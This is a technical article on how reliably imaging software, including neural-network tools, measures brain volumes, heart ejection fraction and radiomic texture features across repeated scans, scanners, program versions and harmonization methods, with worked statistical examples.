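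These figures are too optimistic because a median from pairs of scans understates the error. Two measurements with large errors can still be close together by chance. If the errors follow a bell curve, half of all pairs will show a variation of less than 0.67 times the true within-subject standard deviation. Dividing by 0.67 raises the detectable change to 0.37% for the best programs and 2.5% for Vol2Brain. Even 0.37% is probably low, because some pairs evidently differed much more than the median suggests. With bell-shaped errors and a median of 0.09%, a quarter of the pairs should vary by more than 0.15%, but a quarter varied by more than 0.19% for AssemblyNet and 0.18% for AIRAscore.

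Bürkle and colleagues compare the 0.09% directly with the yearly loss, which makes the margin look more than fivefold. After both corrections, a loss of 0.5% is only about 1.4 times the detectable change. A true loss equal to the detectable change would be missed half the time, because random error is as likely to reduce the measured loss as to increase it. The true loss would have to be about 0.6% for the best programs to have a 90% chance of detecting it. A loss that exceeds the measurement error is evidence only that the brain has shrunk, and healthy brains also shrink.

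There are other reasons to be cautious about the ranking. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with AIRAmed, which makes AIRAscore. The researchers acknowledge that AssemblyNet may do less well on other makes of scanner because it was trained only on Siemens scans. AssemblyNet and Vol2Brain also failed on one scan because the person's head was tilted. The researchers realigned that scan by hand and included the new result, so the table does not count the failure.

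People with a disease may also be harder to measure than healthy volunteers. Van Nederpelt, Amiri and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of brain atrophy measurements in multiple sclerosis using MRI*, scanned 21 people with MS twice on each of three scanners and tested six programs. For two scans on the same scanner, the smallest detectable change in whole-brain volume ranged from 1.02% with SAMSEG to 3.67% with FSL. Both studies tested FreeSurfer and FastSurfer. In the people with MS, the smallest detectable change was 1.56% with FreeSurfer and 1.43% with FastSurfer, compared with 0.58% for both programs in the healthy adults.

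The illness may explain only part of this gap. The scanners also differed, and van Nederpelt and colleagues adjusted each volume for head size, which adds the error of a second measurement. But their participants were more like the people whose brain loss doctors want to follow. The researchers put yearly brain loss in MS at 0.5 to 1.35% and conclude that one or two years are enough to observe it reliably on one scanner. This is about right for SAMSEG, but FSL would need from under three years to more than seven. Still, the ICC for brain volume was above 0.9 for every program, which the researchers class as excellent.

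Blurred scans also make measurements less repeatable. *Test-retest reliability of FreeSurfer measures of neurodegeneration* (2026) reports on 100 older adults, some with memory problems, who were scanned twice, an average of five and a half weeks apart. Repeatability was unrelated to age or diagnosis but was worse when image quality was poor. A hospital that cannot repeat every blurred scan is likely to have larger errors than a study that excludes blurred scans.

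### Software against experts on heart MRI

Repeated scans are also a fairer way to compare software with people, because neither is the reference and either can be more consistent.

Bhuva and colleagues (2019) made this comparison with MRI scans of the heart. They collected pairs of scans from 110 people, 30 of them healthy and the rest with heart disease or other conditions, at five British hospitals. Most had both scans on the same day. An expert with more than 15 years' experience, two trainees who shared the work, and a neural network measured ejection fraction. Random codes kept the readers from knowing which scans came from the same person.

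The coefficient of variation was 6.1% for the expert, 8.3% for the trainees and 8.8% for the network. The differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the network was about as precise as people. However, the network's confidence interval ran from 6.1 to 11.1%, so it could also be less precise. For the expert, the smallest detectable change was about nine percentage points, so an apparent fall in a patient's ejection fraction from 60 to 52% may not reflect a change in the heart.

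The expert also measured one scan from each pair a second time without knowing it was a repeat. The coefficient of variation between these repeat measurements was 5.4%, so most of the expert's 6.1% variation between scans came from drawing the same image differently. The network has no such error, because it always produces the same measurement from the same image. Its results still varied by 8.8% between scans, because the patient lies slightly differently each time and the operator places the slices at a slightly different angle.

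Later software did better on nearly the same set of scans. Davies, Augusto and colleagues trained a new program on scans from 1,923 people at 13 institutions (*Precision measurement of cardiac structure and function in cardiovascular magnetic resonance*, 2022). Joy, Moon and colleagues then tested two versions that draw the inner edge of the heart muscle differently (*Precision, prognosis, and clinical performance of rounded and trabecular segmentation*, 2025).

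| Study | Reader | Variation in ejection fraction | Smallest detectable change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and colleagues | Three clinicians | 6.0% | 8.7 |
| | New program | 4.2% | 7.0 |
| | Commercial program | 10.4% | not given |
| Joy and colleagues | Experienced clinician | 6.1% | 9.4 |
| | Program, rounded outline | 4.7% | 7.1 |
| | Program, detailed outline | 4.5% | 7.5 |

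The commercial program's result shows that automation alone does not make a measurement repeatable. The new programs were significantly more consistent than the clinicians, but much of their advantage comes from avoiding the variation between one reading and the next, which people could also reduce. In the study by Davies and colleagues, the clinicians' variation was 5.1% when they remeasured the same scan. If those errors are independent, averaging three readings of each scan would reduce their overall variation from 6.0% to about 4.3%, almost the same as the program's. However, a clinician took 13 minutes per reading, while the program took 20 seconds per patient.

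It is uncertain how general the advantage is. The evidence comes from one set of paired scans and from research teams with many members in common, and several members of Joy's team own shares in a company commercialising the software. In *Validation of Artificial Intelligence Cardiac MRI Measurements* (2022), researchers scanned 46 other people twice on the same day and found no significant difference in repeatability between their software and manual measurement.

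Even a clear advantage would not mean that the program is more accurate. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that outlines can be consistent and wrong, so they had two observers look for errors that affected at least 5% of the heart's volume. The observers found them in 72 of 34,486 images, or 1 in 479. Most were in conditions missing from the program's training data. In one case, the program labelled a blood clot as heart muscle. If it makes the same mistake on a second scan, the two measurements will agree well.

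Joy and colleagues compared two versions of their program. One draws a smooth outline and counts the small ridges of muscle inside the chamber as blood, while the other traces the ridges and counts them as muscle. The two versions were about equally repeatable for ejection fraction, but in 4,118 healthy people the detailed outline gave an average about four percentage points higher. Repeated scans cannot show which outline a doctor should use. The choice matters because 44 of 1,215 patients fell below the 35% threshold for a defibrillator with one version but not the other.

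These programs can therefore reasonably be called better than an expert if "better" means more consistent on the same scanner. A doctor needs that consistency to follow one patient over time, provided that the program also measures the full amount of any real change.

### Programs that repeat well but miss change

A program that returned 1,300 millilitres for every brain would have a within-subject standard deviation and a repeatability coefficient of zero. Those are perfect scores, even though the program would not be measuring brain volume at all. This fault would be easy to notice because everyone would get the same result.

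A less obvious case appears in *USLR* (2025), which introduces a program for comparing a person's brain scans over time. An algorithm that received two scans of the same person and returned their average volume for each would give identical results, but it could never detect a change. Volumes would still differ between people, so even the ICC would be a perfect 1.

A program can also reduce its random error by shifting its results toward typical anatomy. Suppose a typical hippocampus is 3.50 millilitres, and a program reports the value halfway between that and its measurement. A patient whose hippocampus measures 2.50 millilitres gets a result of 3.00, which looks much healthier. If the hippocampus then shrinks by 0.20 millilitres, the program reports a loss of 0.10. Its random errors are also halved, which halves the repeatability coefficient and makes the program seem twice as precise.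 It is no better at detecting the loss, though, because the loss and the error have shrunk by the same factor. The ICC does not change either, because the differences between people are halved too.

Real programs use information about typical anatomy. *Reliability and sensitivity of two whole-brain segmentation approaches included in FreeSurfer* (Sederevičius, Vidal-Piñeiro and colleagues, 2021) compares two programs, ASEG and SAMSEG, which both combine the brightness of the scan with an atlas, a map of where each structure usually lies. The ASEG atlas comes from 39 hand-labelled brains and the SAMSEG atlas from 20. The atlas helps most where the edge of a structure is faint, but it may move the outline away from the true edge if the patient's anatomy is unusual.

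Many programs also process a person's scans together, using each scan to help interpret the others. In the study of 100 older adults, this generally made FreeSurfer's measurements 15 to 50% more reliable. But it may also make the scans look more alike when the brain has changed.

The choice of what to measure can have a similar effect. *Identical, but not the same* (2010), a study of MRI measurements of the brain's white matter, warns that a very reproducible method may not reflect the quantity of interest at all. Measurements of total brain volume repeat well partly because mistaking grey matter for white matter does not change the total, but they are a poor guide to small structures. The two hippocampi total about seven millilitres. If they lost 5% of that, a brain of 1,300 millilitres would shrink by only 0.03%, too little for any of Bürkle and colleagues' programs to detect.

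Estimates of how much smaller a trial could be are open to the same objection. Davies and colleagues calculate that a trial using ejection fraction would need 46% fewer patients with their program than with clinicians. They compare the change that researchers hope to detect with the variation between repeated scans, assuming that the program measures the full change. A program that halved every change would also halve this variation, so it would appear to need only a quarter of the patients. The calculation also leaves out real differences in how patients respond to treatment, which better software cannot reduce. Joy and colleagues, who estimate a 37% reduction, describe such figures as illustrative.

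### Studies that tested both

To show that a program is useful for following patients, researchers need to test both its repeatability and its response to real change. One way to test the response is to compare people whose brains should be shrinking at different rates. The program should report faster loss in people with Alzheimer's disease than in healthy people of similar age, and the gap should be large relative to the spread within each group. Halving every measured change would not improve this ratio, because it would halve both the gap and the spread.

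*USLR* reports such a test on 46 people with Alzheimer's disease and 23 healthy older adults, followed for up to two years. Processing each person's scans together improved repeatability. It sometimes slightly reduced the reported yearly change, but it separated the two groups better because results varied less within each group. The researchers also estimate that a study of the right hippocampus would need about 45% as many participants as it would with a program that processes each scan separately. That estimate is weaker evidence because the formula keeps the expected change fixed, so it would give a required sample of zero for the algorithm that always returns the average of two scans.

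The same researchers checked whether the order of the scans mattered. They took two scans from a single session and used the outline from one as the starting point for the other. Swapping the scans changed the measured difference, although the brain was the same. With the *USLR* method, which treats all scans alike, swapping them barely changed the result. This test is useful because a program that favours the first scan could create or hide shrinkage, and researchers can run the test without knowing the true value.

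Sederevičius and colleagues tested repeatability in a much larger group of 1,629 people aged 4 to 93. SAMSEG's repeated measurements differed less than ASEG's for all eight brain structures. The conditions were favourable because people stayed in position between scans and the researchers excluded images with visible movement.

When the same people were scanned at least a year apart, SAMSEG measured smaller changes in the hippocampus than ASEG did. This was true for children and adolescents, adults up to 60, and older people. It could mean that SAMSEG missed some of the change or that ASEG overestimated it.

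The researchers compared 20 healthy older adults, 20 people with mild cognitive impairment (a decline in memory or thinking that falls short of dementia) and 20 people with Alzheimer's disease. SAMSEG reported slower shrinkage than ASEG in the first two groups but faster shrinkage in the people with Alzheimer's. A program that understated every change would have reported slower shrinkage in all three. SAMSEG's measurements also differed significantly in nearly all the comparisons between groups, while ASEG's did in only one.

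This is good evidence that SAMSEG's better repeatability did not come from insensitivity to disease. It is weaker evidence that SAMSEG detects disease better than ASEG, because the groups were small and the gaps between them were not significantly larger with SAMSEG. Sederevičius and colleagues also note that they had no ground truth for how much each hippocampus shrank, so they could not tell whether the larger or the smaller changes were more accurate.

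## Changing the scanner, the program or its version

Few hospitals can keep their equipment unchanged for as long as they follow a patient. Between scans, a hospital may replace its scanner, buy a different program or install an update. A patient may also have the two scans at different hospitals. Reproducibility is how closely measurements of an unchanged person agree despite such changes. It is often much worse than repeatability, because each scanner and program has its own bias. A constant bias cancels out only if both measurements share it. Otherwise, the difference between the two biases looks like a change in the patient.

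### Four programs on the same scans

In *Comparative Analysis of Four Commercially Available Artificial Intelligence Software for Brain Volumetry*, Saltarelli, Di Cerbo and colleagues (2026) ran four commercial programs on the same MRI scans of 47 adults with tremor, most of whom had Parkinson's disease. All the scans came from one scanner, so the differences in the results must come from the programs.

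| Program | Both hippocampi (ml) | Lateral ventricles (ml) | Whole brain (ml) |
|---|---|---|---|
| icobrain dm | 9.25 | 42.7 | 1,431 |
| Pixyl | 8.15 | 34.1 | 1,067 |
| Neurophet AQUA | 7.52 | 31.2 | 1,077 |
| mdbrain | 7.18 | 30.0 | 1,130 |

These averages include only patients with a result from all four programs. The widths of the confidence intervals imply about 20 to 24 such patients per structure, so the exact figures are uncertain.

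If a hospital measured a patient's first scan with icobrain dm and the second with mdbrain, the hippocampi would seem to shrink by 22% on average. Switching from icobrain dm to Pixyl would make the whole brain seem to shrink by 25%. At 0.4% a year, the proposed cut-off for disease in multiple sclerosis, a loss of that size would take more than sixty years, so a doctor would probably realise that something was wrong. The apparent 12% fall in hippocampal volume after a switch from Pixyl to mdbrain is more dangerous, because dementia can cause a loss of that size within a few years.

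The study had no reference standard, so it cannot show which program is most accurate. The programs may be measuring different things, since Saltarelli and colleagues point out that whole-brain volume depends on whether a program includes the cerebellum and brainstem. A simpler explanation for icobrain dm's high values may be that it scaled every brain to a standard head size, although the researchers describe all the values as absolute volumes. Scaling would explain why icobrain dm found no significant difference between men and women, while the other three programs found larger brains in men, as expected. It would also explain why icobrain dm's whole-brain volumes varied much less between patients, with a standard deviation of roughly 56 millilitres, compared with 116 to 241 for the others.

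### Why a high correlation can hide an offset

Suppose one program measures three patients' hippocampi as 7, 8 and 9 millilitres, and another measures them as 5, 6 and 7. Both rank the patients in the same order, and a researcher studying the link between hippocampal volume and memory would find the same correlation with either. But if a doctor treats anything below 6.5 millilitres as abnormal, the first program gives no abnormal results and the second gives two.

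An absolute-agreement intraclass correlation (ICC) reveals this problem, but a consistency ICC does not. The consistency ICC counts only random error, and there is none here, so it equals 1. The absolute-agreement ICC also counts the variance between programs as error. That variance is 2 and the variance between patients is 1, so the ICC is 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3.

Saltarelli and colleagues used the consistency type of ICC. Their highest ICC was 0.92, for the lateral ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain. Yet icobrain dm's average for the ventricles was 42% higher than mdbrain's. That offset doesn't lower this type of ICC, and the large differences in ventricle size between people raise it.

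For the hippocampus, even the ranking of patients was unreliable. The ICC was 0.49 for single programs and 0.79 for the average of all four. The researchers cite the second figure as evidence of good reliability, but a hospital that owns one program cannot average four. If the programs' values follow bell curves of similar width, an ICC of 0.49 means that two programs will put two randomly chosen patients in the same order about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time by chance. For the ventricles, they would agree on the order 87% of the time.

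Some pairs of programs are easier to reconcile than others. Pixyl's hippocampal volumes were on average 0.97 millilitres above mdbrain's, and the gap was between 0.52 and 1.42 millilitres for about 95% of patients. A doctor could add 0.97 to an mdbrain result and usually come within 0.45 millilitres of Pixyl's, though that is still an error of up to 6%. No fixed correction would work for Neurophet AQUA and icobrain dm. For about 95% of patients, AQUA's result was between 4.98 millilitres below icobrain dm's and 1.43 above it, and the gap depended on the size of the hippocampus.

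The percentiles that many programs report are less affected. If the manufacturer measured the healthy comparison group with the same program, the bias largely cancels. Percentiles from two programs could still differ because the manufacturers chose different healthy people.

### Moving between scanners

MRI scanners differ in how strongly tissues contrast with one another, how evenly the signal covers the head, and how accurately they reproduce its shape. Even a 1% stretch of the image in every direction raises all measured volumes by 3%.

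In *Benchmarking the Reproducibility of Brain Tissue Segmentation Across MRI Scanners*, Kondrateva, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) found that the volumes of small structures, including the amygdala (under two millilitres), varied by up to 7 to 8% between scans. They question whether anyone could reliably detect a real change of 5 to 10% in structures this small.

*Benchmarking the Reproducibility of Brain MRI Segmentation Across Scanners and Time* (Kondrateva, Barg and Vasiliev, 2025), an earlier version of the work, shows how much of this comes from changing scanners. One healthy person was scanned on the same machine on five consecutive days, then in ten sessions on other machines. The researchers measured all the scans with one program, FastSurfer.

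| Structure | Same scanner (ml) | Other scanners (ml) |
|---|---|---|
| Left hippocampus | 4.42–4.44 | 4.16–4.53 |
| Right amygdala | 1.73–1.75 | 1.50–1.85 |

For the hippocampus, the standard deviation was 0.01 millilitres on the same scanner and 0.10 millilitres across the other scanners. Multiplying these by 2.77, as for a repeatability coefficient, gives smallest detectable changes of about 0.6% and 6%. The figures are rough because they come from one person, but a tenfold difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A study that reports only the same-scanner figure would greatly overstate how well the program can follow patients who change hospitals.

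Ordinary patient records show the same problem. *Automated MRI-based brain volumetry demonstrates excellent intraindividual robustness in short-term follow-up* describes 44 patients who had two scans within about a year, when their brains should have changed little. The median ICC was 0.93, which is what "excellent" in the title refers to. However, when the researchers included scans from outside facilities, the measured changes in individual brain regions ranged from a 38.4% loss to a 68.8% gain.

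### Updates and different computers

An update can change a measurement even if the hospital keeps the same scanner and program. *The effects of FreeSurfer version, workstation type, and Macintosh operating system version* (Gronenschild, Habets and colleagues, 2012) compared measurements of 30 brain scans processed with three versions of FreeSurfer. Volumes from version 5.0.0 differed from those of the two earlier versions by 8.8% on average and by as much as 64%. Changing the type of computer or the version of its operating system produced differences about half as large. The researchers advised teams not to install a major update during a study unless they could process every participant's scans with the new version.

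That study is old, but later versions of FreeSurfer still differ. *Variability in Volumetric Measures Between Different Versions of FreeSurfer* (Rizzo, Shimony and colleagues, 2026) compared versions 5.3 and 7.4 on scans of 18 healthy people. The volumes from the two versions were strongly related, but many were consistently higher or lower in one version, by more than the expected difference between two scans from the same session.

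Such offsets can distort research that combines many studies. In *Human subcortical brain asymmetries in 15,847 people worldwide*, the FreeSurfer version accounted for a third of the variation in left–right asymmetry of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, but only 1% for the hippocampus. Research groups that used different versions may also have had different scanners and participants, so the version may not be the only cause.

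The type of computer can affect a measurement because computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each calculation. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them from left to right, the total rounds back to 1.00 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Real computers keep at least seven digits, but programs for measuring the brain perform huge numbers of calculations that build on one another, so a tiny early difference can eventually shift the position of the whole brain or move a borderline voxel into another structure.

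Researchers can measure this effect by adding random errors to the last digit of a program's calculations and running it repeatedly on the same scan. In *Numerical Uncertainty in Linear Registration*, Mirhakimi, Chatelain and colleagues (2025) did this for the step that lines up a person's brain with a standard template. They ran three programs ten times on each of 100 scans. The typical variation in position was 0.05 millimetres with FSL, 0.07 with ANTs, and about two billionths of a millimetre with SPM. In a few cases FSL or ANTs varied by more than a millimetre, which is about the width of a voxel.

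SPM was stable but not the most accurate. When the researchers inspected the alignments made without added errors, they rejected 26 of 100 from SPM on one template, compared with 5 from FSL and 2 from ANTs.

Neural networks add another source of variation, because rounding also affects their training. Gonzalez-Pepe, Sivakolunthu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain but Useful*, trained FastSurfer repeatedly on the same data, changing only the rounding or the random numbers that set the network's starting point. The networks performed about equally well overall but outlined brain structures differently. In every region of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, their outlines varied more than those from repeated FreeSurfer runs in which the researchers disturbed the rounding. A hospital that keeps using one trained network will not see this variation, but it could appear when the manufacturer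 retrains the network for an update, even if the training data and design stay the same.

Rounding errors may also affect medical conclusions. Chatelain (2026), in *New preprint (bioRxiv 2026)*, announced a study of FreeSurfer measurements in Parkinson's disease. The study introduces the Numerical-Population Variability Ratio, which compares the variation caused by rounding with the variation between people. According to Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the study, it showed that rounding could turn a positive clinical finding into a negative one, or the reverse.

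Suppose rounding adds an error to each person's measurement, with a standard deviation one-fifth as large as the standard deviation between people. Researchers compare patients with healthy volunteers by dividing the difference between the groups by its standard error. Rounding would typically shift this ratio by about 0.2. A ratio of 2.1 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04, and 1.9 to about 0.06, so the same study could find a significant difference on one computer and none on another. Adding more people would not reduce the shift, because the standard error shrinks as fast as the average rounding error. It would help only if the groups really differ, by moving the ratio further from the threshold for significance. Findings that are only just significant are therefore the most likely to lose their significance on another computer.

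### CT settings and contrast dye

CT's physical scale removes only some of these problems. Calibration fixes the values of water and air, but the value of bone still depends on the X-ray tube's voltage, because calcium absorbs low-energy X-rays especially strongly. At a lower voltage, the same vertebra has a higher HU value and looks denser, which could hide bone loss. Westerhoff and colleagues' large CT study found that voltage shifted measured vertebral density.

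Contrast dye, which doctors inject to make blood vessels and organs stand out, contains iodine, which raises the HU value of any tissue that blood reaches. This can change the measured amount of muscle as well as its density. Suppose a program counts a voxel as muscle if its value is above −30 HU. A voxel of muscle mixed with fat might measure −35 without dye and −25 with it, so the patient would seem to have gained muscle. Dye in the aorta can also look as bright as calcified plaque. A hospital that uses old scans for opportunistic screening will have some with dye and some without, and needs to know which are which before comparing them.

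### Keeping conditions the same

The simplest remedy is to measure each patient with the same scanner, settings and program version every time, as Saltarelli and colleagues recommend. If the program has to change and the hospital has kept the original images, it can run the patient's old scans through the new version and compare only the new results. This removes a constant offset between versions. It cannot correct for a new scanner, because the hospital cannot retake the old scans on the new machine. The hospital could instead scan a group of volunteers on both machines during the changeover to estimate the average offset.

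Developers can also keep an old version available for longer. fMRIPrep, a program that prepares brain scans for analysis, now has long-term releases whose results should remain stable for several years. *A numerical variability approach to results stability tests* (2023) describes a test of this stability, which uses random rounding to measure how much a version's results vary when nothing important has changed. If an update shifts the results by more than that, the developers know it has changed the measurement.

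### Correcting for the site with ComBat

Researchers who already have scans from many hospitals often try to remove the differences with statistics, which they call harmonization. A common method is ComBat, which scientists first developed for data on gene activity. It treats each measurement as a sum of several parts:

*y* = *α* + *Xβ* + *γ* + *δε*

Here *y* is the measured value, *α* is the overall average, and *Xβ* is the expected effect of recorded characteristics such as age and diagnosis. *γ* is the site's offset, and *δ* is its scale, the factor by which it exaggerates or reduces differences between patients. *ε* is the individual patient's remaining deviation. ComBat estimates these parts, subtracts the offset and divides the deviation by the scale. If a site's values are 0.2 millilitres too high and its deviations 10% too large, ComBat subtracts 0.2 millilitres and divides each deviation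 by 1.1. When a site has few patients, ComBat also uses the pattern across many measurements to make its estimates more stable.

The method works well if the sites have similar patients, or if the researchers have recorded every important difference between them. Suppose true hippocampal volume is 3.0 millilitres in people with dementia and 3.5 in healthy people. Site A has scanned 80 people with dementia and 20 healthy people, and Site B has scanned 20 people with dementia and 80 healthy people. Site B's scanner adds 0.2 millilitres to every result.

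| | Dementia, Site A | Healthy, Site A | Dementia, Site B | Healthy, Site B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True volume (ml) | 3.00 | 3.50 | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| Measured | 3.00 | 3.50 | 3.20 | 3.70 |
| ComBat without diagnosis | 3.25 | 3.75 | 2.95 | 3.45 |
| ComBat with diagnosis | 3.10 | 3.60 | 3.10 | 3.60 |

The average measurement is 3.1 millilitres at Site A and 3.6 at Site B. Without the diagnoses, ComBat attributes the whole gap of 0.5 to the scanners, although 0.3 of it comes from the patients. The correction therefore makes the data worse. People with the same true volume now differ by 0.3 millilitres between sites, up from 0.2, and the average difference between people with dementia and healthy people across both sites is 0.32 instead of the true 0.5.

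Given the diagnoses, ComBat can compare people with the same diagnosis across sites and find the correct offset of 0.2. But if Site A had scanned only people with dementia and Site B only healthy people, the measured gap would be 0.7, and no calculation could separate the effect of the disease from that of the scanner. Researchers would need to scan some of the same people at both sites.

Phantoms avoid this difficulty because every scanner can scan the same object. Ibrahim, Barufaldi and colleagues (2022), in *MaasPenn Radiomics Reproducibility Score*, used 251 CT scans of one phantom, taken with different scanners and settings. They calculated 91 radiomic features in 160 small regions of each scan and compared all 31,375 pairs of scans. On average, only 28% of the features agreed closely between two scans. Four features, all simple measures of brightness such as the mean, agreed in every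 pair. ComBat raised that number to five.

ComBat helped some pairs more than others, but it did poorly overall, even though having identical "patients" at every site should have suited it. One likely reason is that a single offset and scale cannot describe how texture changes. The most important setting was the reconstruction kernel, which determines how much the scanner smooths or sharpens the image. Smoothing removes much more detail from a rough material than from a uniform one, so a correction that suits one material will be wrong for another. Differences in slice thickness and pixel size also mattered. The make and model of the scanner mattered little if the settings were similar, so hospitals could make their measurements agree considerably better by using the same settings.

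The good result for mean brightness is consistent with the shifts in bone density. The phantom's materials range from cork to plaster resin, and their wide spread of densities raises the agreement score, just as it raises an ICC. If densities have a standard deviation of 300 HU, a constant shift of 20 HU lowers the score only to 0.998. In patients whose vertebral densities have a standard deviation of 40 HU, the same shift would lower it to 0.89, just below the limit of 0.9 that Ibrahim and colleagues used.

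### What the US regulator asks for

The FDA's 2022 guidance on quantitative imaging was still listed as final in August 2026. Its recommendations do not bind manufacturers. According to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Technical Performance Assessments of Quantitative Imaging*, a manufacturer should state how well its software performs, support this with data, and give users enough information to obtain and interpret the measurements.

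A separate FDA document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers updates to AI software. A manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes when it applies to sell a device. Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release the updates it covers without applying again each time (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Other changes may require a new application.

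This lets manufacturers correct faults faster, but the software may then change several times while a doctor is following one patient. Testing each version against a reference standard is not enough to protect that patient. If a plan allows an average error of 5%, one version could measure 5% too high and the next 5% too low. Both would pass, and the update would make an unchanged hippocampus appear to shrink by almost 10%. To prevent this, the manufacturer would also have to run both versions on the same scans, limit the difference between them, and tell hospitals how large that difference is.

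## Objects and simulations whose true values are known

Running two programs on the same scans shows how much their results differ, but not which one is right. To find out, researchers can use a phantom, whose true value they already know, usually because they built it. A simple example is a sealed plastic bottle that holds 50 millilitres of water. If a program's measurements of the bottle average 52 millilitres over many scans, the program has a bias of 2 millilitres. Repeated scans of a patient would not reveal this bias, because the patient's true value is unknown.

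A digital phantom of a few dozen numbers is enough to check whether a program applies a formula correctly. For more demanding tests, researchers simulate both a patient's body and the scanner that images it.

### Working out a texture value by hand

Co-occurrence contrast is a radiomic feature that measures how strongly neighbouring voxels differ in brightness. The program first sorts the voxels into grey levels, for example one level for every 25 HU. It then counts how often each level occurs next to each other level. The table of these counts is the grey-level co-occurrence matrix. Dividing each count by the total gives *p*(*i*, *j*), the share of neighbouring pairs with levels *i* and *j*. The formula for contrast is:

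contrast = Σ (*i* − *j*)² × *p*(*i*, *j*)

This is the average squared difference between neighbouring voxels. The two patches below each contain four voxels of every level from 1 to 4, so they have the same average brightness and differ only in how the voxels are arranged.

| Row | Grouped patch | Squared differences | Mixed patch | Squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 2 2 | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 4 1 4 | 9 + 9 + 9 = 27 |
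| 2 | 1 1 2 2 | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 | 3 2 3 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| 3 | 3 3 4 4 | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 | 4 1 4 1 | 9 + 9 + 9 = 27 |
| 4 | 3 3 4 4 | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 | 2 3 2 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

Each patch has 12 pairs of side-by-side neighbours. The contrast is 4/12, or 0.33, for the grouped patch and 60/12, or 5.0, for the mixed one.

The contrast depends on several choices in the calculation. If the program compares each voxel with the one below it instead, the contrast is 1.33 for the grouped patch and 3.0 for the mixed one. A three-dimensional scan has 13 such directions, including diagonals. A program may calculate the contrast in each direction and average the results, or pool all the pairs and calculate it once. The two methods give the same result for these square patches, which have as many vertical pairs as horizontal ones. In an irregular tumour, some directions contain more pairs than others, so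 the results differ. The width of the grey levels has an even larger effect. If each level covered 12.5 HU instead of 25, neighbours would be about twice as many levels apart, and the contrast would be about four times as high.

### How programs came to agree on the calculation

The Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative (IBSI) is an international collaboration that tries to make radiomics programs calculate features in the same way. Its manual, *Image biomarker standardisation initiative* (Zwanenburg, Leger and colleagues, 2016), defines each feature and gives the correct values for a small digital phantom, a grid of 5 by 4 by 4 voxels with grey levels between 1 and 6. The region of interest excludes some voxels, including one in its interior, so programs also have to handle an irregular shape.

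The correct contrast for this phantom is 5.32 if a program averages the results from the 13 directions and 5.12 if it pools the pairs. Other accepted ways of combining directions give values up to 5.39. A developer whose program returns 5.6 therefore knows it contains a mistake, and can trace it by hand because the phantom is small.

Such mistakes, or at least differences in interpretation, used to be common. *Understanding Sources of Variation to Improve the Reproducibility of Radiomics* describes how 25 research teams ran their own software on the digital phantom to standardise 169 features. At first, fewer than three teams agreed on the value of 76.8% of the features. The teams then corrected their programs over several rounds, until at least six agreed on 95.1%.

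Agreement on a value calculated from a written formula is stronger evidence than agreement between people who trace a hippocampus, because the formula determines the answer and anyone who doubts the agreed value can calculate it independently.

The initiative later did the same for filters, which highlight features such as edges before a program measures texture. A filter replaces each voxel with a weighted sum of the voxels around it. With weights of 1, −2 and 1, voxel values of 3, 3 and 3 give 0, while 3, 3 and 7 give 4, so the filter responds where the brightness changes abruptly. Whybra, Zwanenburg and colleagues (2024) report in *The Image Biomarker Standardization Initiative* that the teams reached at least moderate agreement on only 17 of 36 filtered images at first, and on 33 by the end.

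Nine teams then calculated 486 features from filtered scans of 51 people with soft-tissue cancer. The researchers classed 458 features, or 94%, as reproducible because the confidence interval for the ICC between teams lay entirely above 0.75. Most of the 19 poorly reproducible features involve division by a typical brightness value, which some filters bring close to zero. If one program gets 0.001 for this value and another gets 0.002, the difference is negligible, but dividing the same number by each makes one result twice the other.

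All nine teams worked from the same scans and tumour outlines, so the 94% measures only how well the programs agree on the calculation. It does not measure whether a feature would stay the same if the patient had a second scan or someone else outlined the tumour. Whybra and colleagues state that their work did not address scanning or segmentation. They also pointed out obvious mistakes in the teams' settings, so ordinary users would probably agree less well.

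Programs that follow the standard can still differ. In *Evaluating feature extraction reproducibility across image biomarker standardization initiative‐compliant radiomics platforms*, Shin, Sheen and colleagues (2025) ran three of them on the digital phantom. Only 64 of the 215 standard features were available in a matching form in all three. For those 64, the correlation between any two programs was above 0.999. But one program, PyRadiomics, uses a different formula for kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur, which always gives a result 3 higher. This barely lowers the correlation, which is calculated across all 64 features at once, because the features differ so much in size. A hospital could be badly misled if it compared its patients' kurtosis with values that another hospital had calculated using a different program.

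### Scanning blocks of cork, rubber and plastic

Researchers need a physical object to find out how much the scan itself affects a texture value. They rarely know the true contrast of a block of cork, so they cannot measure bias as they can with a bottle of water. But they do know that the cork stays the same when they move it to another scanner.

In *Measuring computed tomography scanner variability of radiomics features*, Mackin, Fave and colleagues (2015) built a phantom from ten blocks of different materials. Four are 3D-printed plastic honeycombs, and *The impact of the combat method on radiomics feature compensation* lists the others as sycamore wood, rubber particles, two kinds of cork, solid acrylic and plaster resin. The researchers collected 17 CT scans of the phantom from four medical centres, made on 16 scanners according to *Harmonizing the pixel size in retrospective computed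 tomography radiomics studies*. They then compared the variation between these scans with the variation between lung tumours in 20 patients.

For some features, the variation from scanning was similar in size to the variation between tumours. If they were equal, half of the variation in a study that combined patients from all these scanners would come from the scanning. The problem was worst for busyness, which measures how rapidly brightness changes from voxel to voxel, and mildest for texture strength.

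Some of this variation comes from the scan settings rather than the machines. Each centre used its usual settings for chest scans, and the area shown in the image ranged from 25 to 52 centimetres wide. If the images had the same number of voxels across, the voxels in the widest were about twice as wide as those in the narrowest, so a texture formula would compare points about twice as far apart. This fits with a later study by Ibrahim and colleagues, which used a phantom of the same design and found that the settings mattered more than the make of scanner.

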